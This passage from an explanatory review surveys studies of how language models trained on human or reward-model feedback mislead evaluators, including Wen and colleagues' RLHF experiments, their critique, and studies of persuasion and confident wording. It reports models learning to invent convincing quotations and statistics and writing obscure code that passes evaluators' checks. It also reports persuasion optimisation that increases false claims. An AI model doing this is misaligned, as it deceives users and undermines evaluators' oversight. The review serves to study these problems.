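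The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other using a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the evaluators' own checks.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
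|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times. Training hardly changed how often the models were right.

The evaluators did not just become more willing to approve. Suppose half of the answers are right, and let H and F be the shares of right and wrong answers that evaluators approve. Their error rate is then

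e = ½F + ½(1 − H), so H − F = 1 − 2e.

With the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, about half of the reading model's answers were right both before and after training. Evaluators approved right answers more often than wrong ones by about 18 percentage points before training, but by only 4 points after. With the other reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. Belief and irrelevant neuroscience mostly do not seem to make evaluators do worse than chance.

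Wen and colleagues studied examples and evaluators' comments to find out what had misled the evaluators. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing quotations and statistics, to argue consistently for one answer and to make subtler errors about causes. The programming model wrote more tangled programs with fewer separate parts, which still passed the evaluators' own tests. Being hard to read was an advantage for these programs because evaluators could no longer find the error by reading. Processing fluency would predict the opposite. A consistent argument may also have given readers a feeling of understanding, but the study did not measure that.

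Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained the answer. The reward models were not given the passages at all, so they had to score arguments by how they sounded rather than by whether the answers were correct.

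The three then reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. Some of the original result may therefore have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted. They did not rerun the other versions or repeat the human evaluation.

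Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* that many developers shorten texts to save computing power. They had deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate evaluators who have no time to check a long source.

Both results fit the selection model in the previous section, where misleading cues gain most when quality cannot vary. With the shortened passages, quality could hardly vary. The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. But its results with human readers show that arguments from a model trained to score well on a reward model can deceive attentive, paid readers who have the source in front of them.

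### Confident wording and length

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The crowdworkers missed many errors, and missed more in assertive answers.

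Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality, at 0.68. When other crowdworkers rated overall quality, they penalized factual errors much less than refusals to answer. Training on such ratings could reward a model more for sounding sure than for being right. Hosking and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in the RLHF-trained Llama 2, whose answers were more assertive than those of other models with similar quality ratings. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

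Confident wording does not fall under any of the six effects in the earlier table. The most likely explanation for its effect is that readers assume a confident writer knows the subject, but the experiment did not test this explanation. Besides differing in tone, the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer factual claims.

Complex language had a different effect from the jargon in circular explanations. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in complex answers, but the crowdworkers did not notice this and apparently did not treat complexity as a sign of accuracy.

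In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied confidence and length separately. They showed 179 people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Each answer came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or just a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The wording expressed low, medium or high confidence.

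People trusted answers more when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People trusted a random right answer more than a random wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The effect of longer explanations that Steyvers and colleagues found resembles the effect of adding empty padding to psychological explanations. The cause could be that readers feel they understand a longer explanation better, since it gives them more to follow, but the study did not ask people how well they understood.

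Training can also make answers longer. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Singhal and others in which a language model wrote longer, lower-quality answers after it was trained against a reward model based on votes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Hosking and colleagues cite another 2023 study, in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors. People still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human answers 39% of the time, and the researchers thought its wordy, chatty style was part of the reason.

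### Training to change people's minds

Hackenburg and colleagues optimized for changes in opinion instead of approval. In three experiments published in 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers built a reward model from 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far people's opinions moved, and used it to choose between candidate replies. They also trained some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This training did not make the models detectably more persuasive, but it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points.

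The most persuasive models were those that gave the most facts. The researchers tested eight strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals, and telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions.

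These models relied on facts rather than jargon, which had looked like the most promising cue for an optimizer with a fixed conclusion. Most of the facts were relevant to the argument, and fact-checking rated 81% of them as accurate. People may have had good reason to change their minds, because they had learned something. They may also have taken the number of facts as a sign of a strong case. The experiments could not separate these explanations, because no condition varied the number of facts while keeping their relevance and quality the same.

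Greater persuasiveness still came with lower accuracy. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The table compares the average conversation with those in which every choice favoured persuasion. The last two rows show the number of claims multiplied by the share that was accurate or inaccurate.

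| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims | about 4.7 | about 15.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, its claims became 2.5 points less accurate but no more persuasive. False claims were also no more persuasive than true ones in the other conditions. But readers who cannot tell the two apart cannot penalize the false ones, so searching for persuasive replies does little to exclude them.

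A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants had kept between 36% and 42% of the original shift in opinion.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested the role of quantity more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

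The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. They also limited one group of AI conversations to replies of human length and speed. The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted AI only tied them. This shows that volume matters, but because the limit changed length, speed and the number of facts together, their effects can't be separated.

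After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive (+1.0 point, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). This is consistent with the earlier estimate of 0.3 points per claim, since 1.6 extra claims would then add about half a point, which is within that interval.

The effect extended to behaviour. In another of the 2026 experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate their own money to Save the Children.

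### Polished prose in scientific papers

When anyone can easily produce polished text, polish should become a worse guide to quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that scientists post online, usually before peer review. They estimated from the words in each abstract whether the authors had used a language model, and measured the writing's complexity by the length of its sentences and words.

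Preprints with more complex writing were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern. In the preprints, the link between promotional language and later publication reversed in a similar way.

Complex prose was associated with weaker papers here, although a cue that anyone can add should simply become uninformative. One possible reason is that authors with weaker results relied more on AI, so complex prose reflected how much help they had needed. Kusumegi and colleagues did not test this. Their method also misses authors who edit AI text heavily, and their data end in June 2024, before much more capable models appeared.

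The study measures quality by publication and reviewers' scores, which are both evaluators' judgements. If complex writing had fooled the reviewers, it should have raised the scores of AI-assisted papers, but it was associated with lower scores. The result therefore shows that complex writing lost its value as a sign of quality. It is not evidence that irrelevant technical content persuades experts, but it does suggest a problem for readers who still use complex writing as a quick way to judge quality.

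### When persuasion makes people more accurate

The same persuasive abilities can lead people towards the truth. In the quiz experiment described earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made people more accurate when it argued for the right answer. The 2026 report by Hackenburg and colleagues cites one study in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories and another in which it persuaded people to reject them. In these cases, people's final beliefs depended mainly on which side the model argued for.

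A debate between two models could reduce that dependence, because the judge hears a case for each answer. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Khan and others whose main result is its title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. If both sides can use confident wording and long explanations, these cues give neither an advantage, and the side defending the true answer may have better evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll point out that the judges in that research could check the arguments against several sources of information. The reward models that Wen and colleagues used had only the argument itself.

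Developers can also make a cue more informative. Language models often have a usable internal estimate of whether their answer is right, but their ordinary explanations convey little of it. In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' estimates ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 75% to 78% of the time, while people who read the explanations did so 59% to 60% of the time.

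The researchers used the data from their second experiment to simulate a model that writes "I am not sure" when its confidence in an answer is low and "I am sure" when it is high. With this wording, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' accuracy. But the wording did not help them answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most did not know enough about the subjects to find a better answer, even when they had reason to doubt the model's.
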